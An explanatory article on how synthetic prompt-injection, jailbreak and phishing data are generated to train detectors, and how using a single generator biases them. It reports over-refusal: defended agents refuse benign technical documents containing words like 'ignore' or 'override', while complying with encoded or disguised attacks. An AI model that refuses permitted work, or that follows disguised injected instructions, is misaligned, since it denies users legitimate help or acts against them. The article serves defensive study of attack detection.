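# Using several language models to generate synthetic attack data, and the bias that comes from using one

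## How synthetic attack data are made and used to train detectors

Synthetic attack data are example attacks that a language model writes so that developers can train or test a detector. A detector is a classifier that labels a text, such as an e-mail or a request to a chatbot, as an attack or as benign. The language model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the organisation that trained it is called its provider.

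Some developers generate all their attack data with one language model, which is convenient but risky. Each model's output has characteristic wording, length and layout, and a detector trained on only one model's attacks may learn these patterns instead of the attack, an error called single-generator bias. If the same model also generated the test set, testing won't reveal the error. One proposed remedy is to mix generators from different providers, but researchers disagree about how much this helps.

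### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and phishing

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an application combines with its own trusted prompt, so that the model does what the attacker wants. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the attack by this combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. The attacker may type the instructions directly or leave them in an e-mail or web page that the model will later process. A jailbreak is a request designed to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Phishing is a deceptive message that imitates legitimate communication to get the recipient to click a link, open an attachment, give up information or comply with a fraudulent request (following *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, 2026).

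Sources draw these distinctions differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) point out in *BinaryShield* that OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Two datasets with the same label may therefore contain different kinds of prompts. If a detector trained on one performs poorly on the other, the cause may be this difference rather than the model that generated the data.

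Some detectors are small language models fine-tuned for the task, some are large ones, and some are simple statistical models that take a larger model's internal activations as input. Most produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. All of them are trained on labelled examples and learn the regularities in those examples.

### Why developers generate attacks

Real attacks are plentiful, but most developers cannot obtain them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* that privacy concerns limit the collection and release of phishing e-mails, which arrive in personal and company mailboxes. They obtained 3.8 million reported e-mails through a partnership with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition that pools its members' reports. Access to attacks on language models can be restricted even within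 a single firm. Gill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe services that are not allowed to share user prompts across compliance boundaries, so an attack caught in one service can go unnoticed in another for months.

Most of the widely used public e-mail corpora date from before 2010, according to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) adds that many are imbalanced, and that much research depends on small public datasets or on private ones that outsiders cannot obtain. Park and colleagues compared recent phishing with a historical corpus and found that the share of requests in invoice-themed phishing that asked for offline contact, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A detector trained on the older invoice e-mails would have learned to associate this kind of phishing with links.

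Attackers have also begun to write with language models. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* reports an experiment by Pajola and colleagues in which conventional classifiers, trained on the old corpora, lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on e-mails written by a language model. The training e-mails were older as well as written by people, so the drop can't be attributed to machine authorship alone. The result still gives developers a reason to want newer and machine-written examples.

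For attacks on language models, the main reason to use synthetic data is speed. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Cisco's system, notes that detectors often misclassify attacks absent from their training data. When Cisco's analysts identify a new technique, they add it to a program that applies it to a stock of harmful intents to produce training examples, so they don't have to wait until they have collected enough real samples. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), from the bank Capital One, gives another reason. A company's detector may have to catch requests that look harmless outside that company's business, and public datasets do not contain them.

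These motives also apply outside security. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, list scarcity, privacy and cost as general reasons for using synthetic data, and warn that such data can amplify existing biases or introduce new ones.

### The pipeline, and who wrote what

Pipelines differ in detail, but developers typically list attack types, instruct a generator to write examples, have a second model check the labels, remove near-duplicates, and split what remains into a training set and a test set. At every step, it matters who wrote the attacks and who wrote the benign examples, because a detector can learn any difference between the two groups of authors.

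Developers list the types of attack before generating any examples, and a type missing from the list will probably be missing from the data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules name forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Including permitted content helps keep the detector from blocking harmless questions.

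The next step is to write the instruction, which can ask for new text based on a category or a description of a known technique, or supply an existing attack and ask for a variation. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) collected about 4,500 prompts from internal and public sources, gave 3,500 of them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to produce variations, and kept 1,000 for evaluation. Starting from existing prompts brings in ideas from many authors, but the rewritten versions still share one model's phrasing.

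Ordinary models refuse many requests for attacks, so Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse. It writes both the harmful and the harmless queries, and further steps translate and paraphrase them for variety. Because the same model writes both classes, a detector can learn little from signs of who wrote these queries. However, the training data also include extra jailbreak attempts written by a language model, which appear only on the attack side, and harmless queries collected from external contractors rather than real users, which appear only on the benign side. A detector could in principle do slightly better by telling these two sources apart. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), suggests that training data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

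Other datasets draw their phishing and legitimate e-mails from unrelated sources. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 2,500 phishing e-mails from the Nazario collection, dated 2015 to 2024, and 2,500 legitimate ones from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Although no language model generated these e-mails, authorship still predicts the label almost perfectly. Replacing the phishing half with one model's output would leave that problem in place and make the phishing e-mails more uniform.

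A second model then checks the labels. In the pipeline of Rad and colleagues, an evaluation model compares each rewritten example with its source. If the rewrite no longer deserves the same label, the evaluator gives the reason and the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. HASTE uses a separate model to judge whether an attack worked, but GPT-4o, which wrote the attacks, also sorts them into types. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The LLM Data Auditor*, a survey of synthetic data, caution that language models used for scoring and filtering introduce their own biases. The checker's rejections shape the data as much as the generator's sentences do. Swanda and colleagues keep human reviewers at this stage, partly to notice when the automatic labels drift from human judgement.

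Removing near-duplicates only partly fixes monotony in synthetic data. A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of word sequences two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. MinHash is a fast way to approximate it. Rad and colleagues convert each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and reject a rewrite whose vector is too close to the original's. Both methods catch copies, but they can't be expected to catch two attacks on different subjects that share the same polite opening and tidy paragraphs.

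*JavelinGuard* (2025), a security vendor's paper, describes a finished dataset. The developers combined public attack collections with attacks generated by scripts and a language model, removed trivial duplicates, and ended with 120,021 examples, 75,250 of them safe. The safe examples include hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks because they share keywords with them.

The last step is to split the data into training and test sets. HASTE uses a standard 80/20 split. If the split is random, the same generator, often following the same instruction, wrote both sets. HASTE's developers also held back 1,000 prompts, which are a better check because GPT-4o did not rewrite them, although they come from the same collection as the seeds.

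### How to score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, 100 of them attacks, and a detector gives these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Benign texts | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, which is 80/100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that set off an alarm, which is 45/900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is 80/125, or 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here that is 160/225, or 0.71.

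F1 ignores the true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect detector. In the example, it is 67,500 / 99,216, or 0.68.

Unlike all these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. Random guessing therefore gives 0.5. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

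A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates that real services need. Swanda and colleagues stress both this need and the rarity of attacks in ordinary traffic. If the example's recall and false positive rate stay the same but only 100 of 100,000 texts are attacks, the detector catches 80 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms. F1 then falls to 0.03 and MCC to 0.11. F1 and MCC scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of attacks.

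### Shortcut learning and the three forms of the bias

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but isn't what makes the answer right. The model does well on data where the cue still predicts the answer and fails where it doesn't. For example, a classifier trained to detect malicious prompts may learn that texts formatted like one jailbreak dataset are malicious and that texts formatted like Enron e-mail are benign (Fomin, 2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*).

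Fomin looked for such dataset-specific cues by training classifiers on the internal features of language models across 18 datasets, then retraining them with each dataset left out in turn. He counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight shrank sharply or changed sign, because this meant it had depended on a particular dataset. Features whose weights stayed about the same probably reflected attacks in general. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts, depending on the language model. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy.

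With synthetic attack data, the trouble takes three forms, and they do different damage.

When a generator writes all the attacks and people write all the benign texts, authorship predicts the label. The detector's score then acquires an authorship term, a part that reflects who wrote the text rather than what it asks for. In the extreme case, the detector recognises the generator and nothing else. On a test set built the same way, it has a recall of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and an MCC of 1, but it would flag every harmless e-mail from the same generator and miss every attack written by a person.

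The generator may also never write certain attacks, because it refuses to, because the list omits them, or because it keeps repeating a few familiar scripts. The detector then doesn't learn to recognise those attacks, even if authorship doesn't predict whether a message is an attack. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) concludes from its review of existing datasets that detectors trained only on machine-written phishing overlook structural and linguistic patterns of traditional phishing, and that detectors trained only on traditional collections miss the machine-written kind. It uses this conclusion to support a mixed dataset. The missing attacks could be very specific. In the real mail studied by Park and colleagues, 64.6% of the PDF attachments combined an invoice, a request for offline contact and the impersonation of a private company, and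 a generator asked only for the body of an e-mail would never produce such attachments.

In the remaining form, the training and test sets come from the same source. This inflates the detector's score without making the detector worse. Fomin measured the effect for whole datasets. A simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same sources, and 0.912 on datasets entirely absent from training. On individual datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

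The gap was 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attack and benign examples, so it can't be explained only by single-class datasets, where any sign of origin reveals the label. The whole gap can't be attributed to authorship either, because the datasets also differ in topic, format and type of attack. Isolating the generator's share would require a test that holds the attack types and instructions fixed and changes only the model that writes the data.

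## The case that a single generator biases a detector

A detector can classify a text by the request it contains or by signs of its source. Under two simplifying assumptions, probability theory gives the weight an ideal detector would put on each. The case that a single generator biases a detector rests on that calculation, and on evidence that language models leave recognisable traces in their output and that classifiers learn these traces in training.

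### The authorship term

Split a text into its content c, meaning what it asks for, and its style s, meaning its wording, length and layout. The odds of an attack are the probability that the text is an attack divided by the probability that it is benign. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the prior odds (how common attacks are to begin with) multiplied by a likelihood ratio (how much more often such a text occurs among attacks than among benign texts). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If content and style are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio also splits in two:

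log [P(attack | c, s) / P(benign | c, s)] = log [p(c | attack) / p(c | benign)] + log [p(s | attack) / p(s | benign)] + log [P(attack) / P(benign)]

The first term is the evidence from content, the middle term compares how often the style occurs in the two classes, and the last term is the prior log-odds. If we also assume that style depends only on the author, the middle term becomes the authorship term. If generator A wrote every attack and people wrote every benign text, this term is log [p(s | A) / p(s | people)], which does not depend on what the text asks for. The term is zero if the same authors wrote both classes in the same proportions, because the style is then equally likely in both.

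The standard training objective for classifiers favours scores that match the true log-odds in the training data, so a detector that learned perfectly would include the authorship term in its score, even though it doesn't calculate the terms separately. The bias therefore doesn't require a fault in the training procedure, since the term makes the detector more accurate on the training data. Real detectors learn imperfectly and may not use a detectable artefact, so the formula describes the score that training favours, which a given detector may not have learned.

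Neither assumption holds strictly. Style depends on content if, for example, a generator writes invoice e-mails formally and prize notices with exclamation marks. The middle term should then be log [p(s | c, attack) / p(s | c, benign)], which compares how likely the style is in attack and benign texts with the same content. The simpler version would count some evidence twice.

The second assumption fails when the style is part of the attack. Phishing messages are often urgent no matter who writes them, and some jailbreaks encode a request to hide it. In these cases, style is evidence of an attack as well as of authorship, and a detector that ignored style would lose both kinds of evidence.

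### A worked example

Suppose generator A wrote all the attacks in a training set, and 60% of them contain a stock phrase. People wrote all the benign texts, and 5% of those contain the phrase. The likelihood ratio for style is 0.60/0.05, or 12, when the phrase is present and 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, when it is absent. Attacks and benign texts are equally common, so the prior odds are 1. The detector raises an alarm when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.7.

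The detector now receives two new texts. The first is an attack written by a person. It doesn't contain the phrase, and its content is five times as common among attacks as among benign texts. The second is a benign text that happens to contain the phrase, and its content is five times as common among benign texts as among attacks.

| | Content ratio | Style ratio | Odds of attack | Score | Score from content alone |
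|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attack, no phrase | 5 | 0.42 | 2.11 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Benign text with the phrase | 0.2 | 12 | 2.40 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The detector misses the attack and flags the harmless text. If it had used only content, it would have classified both correctly. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the harmless text scores higher than the attack. With a threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag both, and with 0.75 it would flag neither.

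The effect on a whole test set can be worse than these two cases suggest. If every text had a content ratio of either 5 or 0.2, the detector would flag exactly those texts that contain the phrase, whatever their content. On new attacks by A and new benign texts by people, it would have a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On attacks by people who use the phrase as rarely as other writers do, recall would fall to 0.05, the same as the false positive rate, so a flag would be no evidence of an attack. The detector would also flag 60% of A's benign texts.

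The phrase is only one cue, and a real generator has many. Adding attacks from a second generator that seldom used the phrase would bring the ratio below 12, which is the basic argument for mixing generators.

### How recognisable a generator is

The example assumes that a generator's style differs measurably from that of other authors. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how distinct language models are from one another. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each to predict which model wrote a response. On another 1,000 responses from each model, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

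Much of the signal is in ordinary words. After the researchers removed special characters and shuffled the words of each response, a newly trained classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. A simpler model that saw only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Its strongest cues included "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude, so stock phrases are a realistic kind of artefact. Layout alone gave 73.1% accuracy when the researchers blanked out the text and kept only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists.

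Instructions about style only slightly reduced how accurately classifiers identified the source model. In a separate test with four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% on ordinary responses to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts were 88.3% to 99.1% accurate on responses to other collections. These results support the assumption that style depends largely on the author, at least for ordinary chat.

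By contrast, changing how a single model selects words made little detectable difference to its text. When Llama 3.1 8B generated responses with two sampling methods, a classifier told them apart at most 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who adjusts the sampling settings to make a dataset more varied will probably still have text recognisable as one model's.

Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses of the five chat models and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarizing each response in one paragraph. Translation replaces all the original wording, so much of the remaining signal must come from the responses' content and structure. The generator therefore affects content as well as style, and an authorship term that covers only style understates the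 bias.

These figures suggest that rewriting every attack in a dataset with a second model won't remove the first model's traces. They don't show that a classifier trained on the original texts would still recognise their source after paraphrasing, because each kind of rewriting had its own classifier.

A habit learned from one model's text may also appear in another's. The researchers trained a classifier on responses from four of the chat models and Microsoft's Phi-4, but not Grok. When they ran it on Grok's responses, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A detector that had learned ChatGPT's habits from ChatGPT-written attacks might likewise flag harmless text from a model absent from its training data.

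Models from 2024 or earlier wrote all these responses to general prompts. Their individual habits might be less apparent in attacks written to a narrow instruction. The experiments also compared models with one another, whereas the example compares a model with people.

### Membership-inference tests that react to machine text

Privacy research provides evidence of how machine-written text differs from human writing. Membership-inference tests are used to judge whether a text was in a language model's training data. Most rely on the probability that the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for texts it was trained on. But machine-written text also tends to have a high probability, because a model writes by choosing likely words, so it can be mistaken for training data.

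In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured how much this matters by applying five tests to GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model with public training data. In the ordinary set-up, the tests had to separate human-written texts in the training data (members) from human-written texts outside it (non-members). In the synthetic set-up, the members stayed the same, but a language model wrote a new continuation of up to 200 tokens from the first 30 tokens, or word fragments, of each non-member.

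The results below for Wikipedia articles are AUROCs, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The loss test uses the probability of the whole text. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, and Min-K%++ adjusts that score for the probabilities the model gives to other possible tokens. The reference test compares the text's loss under two models, and the zlib test divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

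| Test | Non-members by people | By GPT-Neo 2.7B | By Llama 3.1 8B | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.657 | 0.238 | 0.198 | 0.387 |
| Min-K% | 0.650 | 0.080 | 0.169 | 0.332 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.637 | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.262 |
| Reference | 0.606 | 0.061 | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| Zlib | 0.623 | 0.687 | 0.746 | 0.650 |

With Llama's continuations, the loss test ranked the machine-written text above a real training text in about 80% of pairs, so it was in effect detecting machine text. The first three tests failed this way even when a different provider's model had written the continuations.

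Naseh and Mireshghallah describe zlib as the only exception, but the reference test also stayed above 0.5 for Llama and GPT-3.5, as did several results on scientific papers. Zlib was also affected, with its AUROC rising from 0.623 to 0.958 when Llama 2 7B wrote the continuations. The members had not changed, so this apparent improvement came from the new non-members, either from their authorship or from something that changed with it, such as length.

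A later paper, *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025), explains why the two tasks are so close. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the best statistic for both is the probability of a text under the model divided by its probability in human writing. For detecting machine text, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses.

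The proof for membership assumes a model so large and thoroughly trained that the probability it gives a text equals that text's share of the training data. Suppose the text appears k times among N training examples and has probability q in human writing. The chance of seeing k copies with a deliberate insertion, divided by the chance without one, is k/(Nq). Since k/N is the model's probability for the text, this is the same statistic as before. Real models are usually trained on each example only about once, and Koike and colleagues accept that other statistics may do better in practice.

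When one generator writes all the attacks and people write all the benign texts, the authorship term is the logarithm of this ratio, applied to style alone. Training on such data pushes a detector toward learning the ideal test for machine authorship, along with whatever it learns about attacks.

Koike and colleagues also compared 15 existing methods on both tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 means identical order. Binoculars, a method designed to detect machine text, did best on both. Zlib dropped from tenth place on membership to fourteenth on machine text. Koike and colleagues attribute this to machine text being both more probable and easier to compress, so dividing one quantity by the other cancels most of the difference. This explanation fits zlib's modest changes in the table better than its jump to 0.958.

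None of the five tests in the privacy study learned from labelled examples, so they can't have picked up a shortcut in training. Their failure shows that a strong sign of authorship can overwhelm a weak sign of something else. The membership signal was weak from the start, with an AUROC of about 0.65, whereas a prompt injection or a request for a password may give a detector a much stronger signal.

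### Traces in trained classifiers

In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers absorb a generator's traces during training. They tried to tell, from a classifier's behaviour alone, whether its training data included text from a language model. They fine-tuned hundreds of small classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news by topic or detect spam. They trained some only on real data and others on synthetic data from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B or ChatGLM3, either alone or mixed with real data.

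In the simplest audit, the auditor sends 200 synthetic texts to a classifier, records its average confidence in the correct label, and compares this with a threshold set using 20 other classifiers whose training data are known. Across the tasks and mixtures, this method identified the kind of training data with an average accuracy of 0.868, where guessing gives 0.5. An auditor with full access to the classifier, who could craft special inputs, reached 0.944. Even when the training data combined real texts with output from all four models, this stronger audit had an accuracy of 0.892.

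The researchers made sure that the classifiers trained on synthetic data performed about as well on real test data as those trained on real data, so the usual accuracy figures would not have shown the difference.

However, the models had written examples for every label, spam and legitimate mail alike, so authorship did not predict the label. The classifiers had learned something characteristic of synthetic data even though training did not reward them for using it to predict the label. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model writing to a given label produces unusually clear, typical examples, which make any classifier trained on them more confident about similar texts. Their study supports the premise that training leaves a trace, but it doesn't measure an authorship term.

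In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten fake-news classifiers on about 4,200 real articles by people, 4,100 fake articles by people and 4,100 fake articles by ChatGPT, so machine-written text appeared only in the fake class. The classifiers caught between 98% and nearly 100% of new fake articles by ChatGPT, but only 56% to 78% of those by people.

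The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. The classifiers had correctly accepted 80% to 93% of real articles before paraphrasing, but they accepted only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases, even though these scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. The classifiers thus made both errors in the worked example, missing fakes written by people and rejecting true stories reworded by a machine.

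The classifiers recognised almost all of ChatGPT's fake articles, even though these had been made more lifelike. ChatGPT had worked from the titles and descriptions of existing fake articles, which raised a measure of resemblance to human-written fakes to 71.8%, from 1.2% with a bare request for fake news.

Su and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding machine-paraphrased real news to the training data, so that machine authorship no longer implied a fake. The classifiers then accepted 89% to 95% of paraphrased real articles as real, and caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. Adding real news should by itself make a classifier call fewer articles fake, so the second gain is hard to explain unless the classifiers had been relying on authorship.

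The result may overstate the danger for attack detectors. Whether a story is true often depends on facts outside the text, so a classifier has little content to learn from and is more likely to rely on style. A phishing e-mail usually has to contain the attacker's request, which gives a detector content to learn from.

In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues show more clearly how far a detector could be misled in principle. They used one model, Llama 3 8B, to reword true and false stories, and arranged the data so that traces of the rewording went with one label in training and the other in the test. Averaged over 16 datasets, the accuracy of five trained detectors fell from 77–80% to 11–23%. Guessing would have given roughly 50% on a balanced test, so the detectors must have followed the traces rather than the content. Two language models that were given instructions but not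 trained on these data lost only a few points. Real data are unlikely to reverse a cue so completely, so the figures are best read as a worst case.

### Shortcuts that come from the attack's wording

A detector trained on attacks from a single generator can also learn to rely on words that the generator repeats in every attack, even if the detector can't recognise the generator itself. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) provides evidence of this kind of shortcut in prompt-injection defences. Li and Zhao tested agents rather than separate detectors. The agents were language models that carry out tasks with tools such as file search, and they had been given extra training to resist injected instructions.

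The clearest evidence concerns hard negatives, here technical documents containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". An undefended Llama 3 8B refused none of the 61 documents. It refused 70.5% after training with StruQ, a defence that separates instructions from data, and 24.6% after training with SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer safe responses.

SecAlign refused 14 of 31 documents about security but only one of 30 general documents. It seems to have learned to treat suspicious words in a security context as dangerous. This shortcut is narrower than reacting to the words alone, but it still doesn't involve assessing any instructions in the text. Li and Zhao attribute it to training data in which such words are frequent in attacks and rare in benign examples. They say position is another likely cue, because injected instructions tend to come at the end of the input.

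The same models often complied with attacks that lacked the familiar wording. Undefended Llama 3 complied with 14% of attacks that hid a request by encoding it, compared with 86% after StruQ training and 81% after SecAlign. For attacks disguised as a legitimate purpose, such as testing or fiction, the rate rose from 22% to 78% after StruQ and 73% after SecAlign.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the defences fail in general, because Li and Zhao chose the examples for difficulty. They selected 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. Some of the decline therefore comes from how the attacks were selected. The results also varied by model. Undefended Mistral 7B refused only 12.8% of the attacks, and StruQ training raised this to 18.0%.

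Another part of the study avoids this selection. On 97 ordinary agent tasks, undefended models failed to produce a valid first action 2% to 3% of the time, while models with StruQ or SecAlign failed 46% to 77% of the time. At that point, the models had not yet read any outside text that could contain an attack. Many of StruQ's failures were malformed output, which may reflect damage to the model's general ability to use tools, so these failures are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the refused documents.

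The trigger words in these experiments are associated with the attack class no matter who writes the attacks, so they don't identify an author, and the second assumption behind the authorship term fails. A generator that opens most of its attacks with the same few words would strengthen this association. A detector could then learn to rely on those words as a shortcut, even if the same generator had also written the benign texts.

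## The case for mixing generators from different providers

Organisations train their language models on different data and in different ways, so the models' outputs have different patterns and omissions. Supporters of mixing argue that using several generators is therefore safer than using one, because each model's patterns appear in only part of the attack data and one model may produce attacks that another never does. A detector trained on the mixture should rely less on any one model's style and learn to recognise more kinds of attack.

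Developers give similar reasons when they describe their data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Its developers expect "diversity of model architectures, training corpora, and generation styles" to give their data broad coverage. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) built the 4,053 jailbreak conversations in *SafeDialBench* with GPT-4, Doubao and ChatGLM, "reducing the risk of bias inherent in a single model". People write the attacks and the models write the chatbot's replies, so mixing models varies the replies more than the attacks.

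Mixing generators from different providers dilutes the habits of each one, so that a habit appears in the data only in proportion to its generator's share, though it never quite disappears. Mixing can also fill gaps, because the data will include a kind of attack if even one generator writes it. If each of four generators had a 30% chance of never writing a certain kind of attack, and these chances were independent, the chance that all four would omit it would be only 0.8% (0.3 to the fourth power). The independence assumption is weak, because models from different providers often refuse the same requests.

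### The worked example with four generators

In the earlier example, generator A wrote every attack and used a stock phrase in 60% of them, while people wrote the benign texts and used it in 5%. Suppose instead that A writes a quarter of the attacks and generators from three other providers write the rest. Each of those three uses the phrase in 5% of its texts, as people do.

The phrase then occurs in 18.75% of attacks, the average of 60%, 5%, 5% and 5%. When the phrase is present, the likelihood ratio for style falls from 12 to 3.75 (0.1875/0.05). When it is absent, the ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.86 (0.8125/0.95). The two texts that the detector got wrong now score as follows.

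| | Content ratio | Style ratio | Odds of attack | Score | Score with A alone | Score from content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attack, no phrase | 5 | 0.86 | 4.28 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Benign text with the phrase | 0.2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector classifies both correctly. The attack also scores well above the harmless text, so the result no longer depends on the exact threshold.

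The improvement extends to a whole test set. If every text has a content ratio of either 5 or 0.2, as in the earlier example, then five-sixths of attacks and one-sixth of benign texts must have the higher ratio. The new detector flags exactly the texts with the higher ratio, so its recall is 0.83 and its false positive rate is 0.17, regardless of who or what wrote the texts. When A was the only generator, recall on attacks by people was 0.05, and the detector flagged 60% of A's benign texts. However, mixing here also raises the false positive rate on benign texts by people from 0.05 to 0.17.

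In general, the authorship term for a mixture is

log [Σ w(g) p(s | g) / p(s | people)]

where w(g) is the share of attacks that generator g wrote and the sum runs over all the generators. When only A has the habit, the ratio for a text with the phrase is 1 + 11w, where w is A's share. It is 12 for A alone, 6.5 with two equal generators, 3.75 with four and 2.1 with ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few generators.

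The two errors in the example are easy to correct because both scores were close to the threshold. Even if A still wrote 90% of the attacks, the scores would be 0.71 and 0.69, and the detector would classify both texts correctly. The style ratio is therefore a better guide to the remaining bias than whether these two errors disappear.

The example also favours mixing because only A has a stock phrase. Suppose instead that each of the four generators has its own, which it uses in 60% of its texts while the other generators and people use it in 5%, and that the phrases occur independently. A harmless text with just one of the phrases scores 0.40, so mixing still removes the false alarm. But the human-written attack, with none of the phrases, scores 0.68 again, and the detector misses it. Each generator leaves out its own phrase 40% of the time, while people leave it out 95% of the time, so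 the absence of all four phrases is as strong a sign of human authorship as the absence of A's phrase was before.

A detector that learned all four habits would therefore still treat human writing as a sign of safety. Adding more providers can't correct this if each one brings its own habit. The developer would have to add attacks written by people or benign texts written by the same generators.

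### How mixing changed self-bias in benchmarks

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured the effect of mixing on a related error. They had language models write benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with answers, and found that models tend to do better on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Yuan and colleagues call this self-bias and define it in two steps. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They then subtract the result for a human-written benchmark from the result for the model's own:

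self-bias = (accuracy / reference average) on own benchmark − (accuracy / reference average) on human-written benchmark

For instance, if a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and 60% on the human-written one, and the reference models average 60% on both, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10.

The study used seven generators from five providers: two models from OpenAI, two from Alibaba, and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Before mixing their benchmarks, the researchers had the models revise one another's work. Each generator took its topics from a list based on all the generators' suggestions. A randomly chosen generator reworded each question, and the original generator reconsidered its answer after seeing the others' answers. The researchers then combined the revised benchmarks, either in equal shares or with more weight for the less biased ones.

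The table gives the average self-bias for three subjects. The number in brackets is the correlation between models' results on the generated benchmark and on a human-written one, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| One generator, revised with the others' help | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
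| Revised benchmarks, equal shares | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| Revised benchmarks, weighted shares | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Combining the benchmarks reduced self-bias far more than revising them did. The researchers kept the benchmark size the same before and after mixing, so additional questions can't explain the improvement. In another test, they increased the size from 50 to 200 questions per subtask, and self-bias in the equal mixture stayed at about 0.021. Adding more generators did reduce it, from 0.031 with three generators in equal shares to 0.008 with seven.

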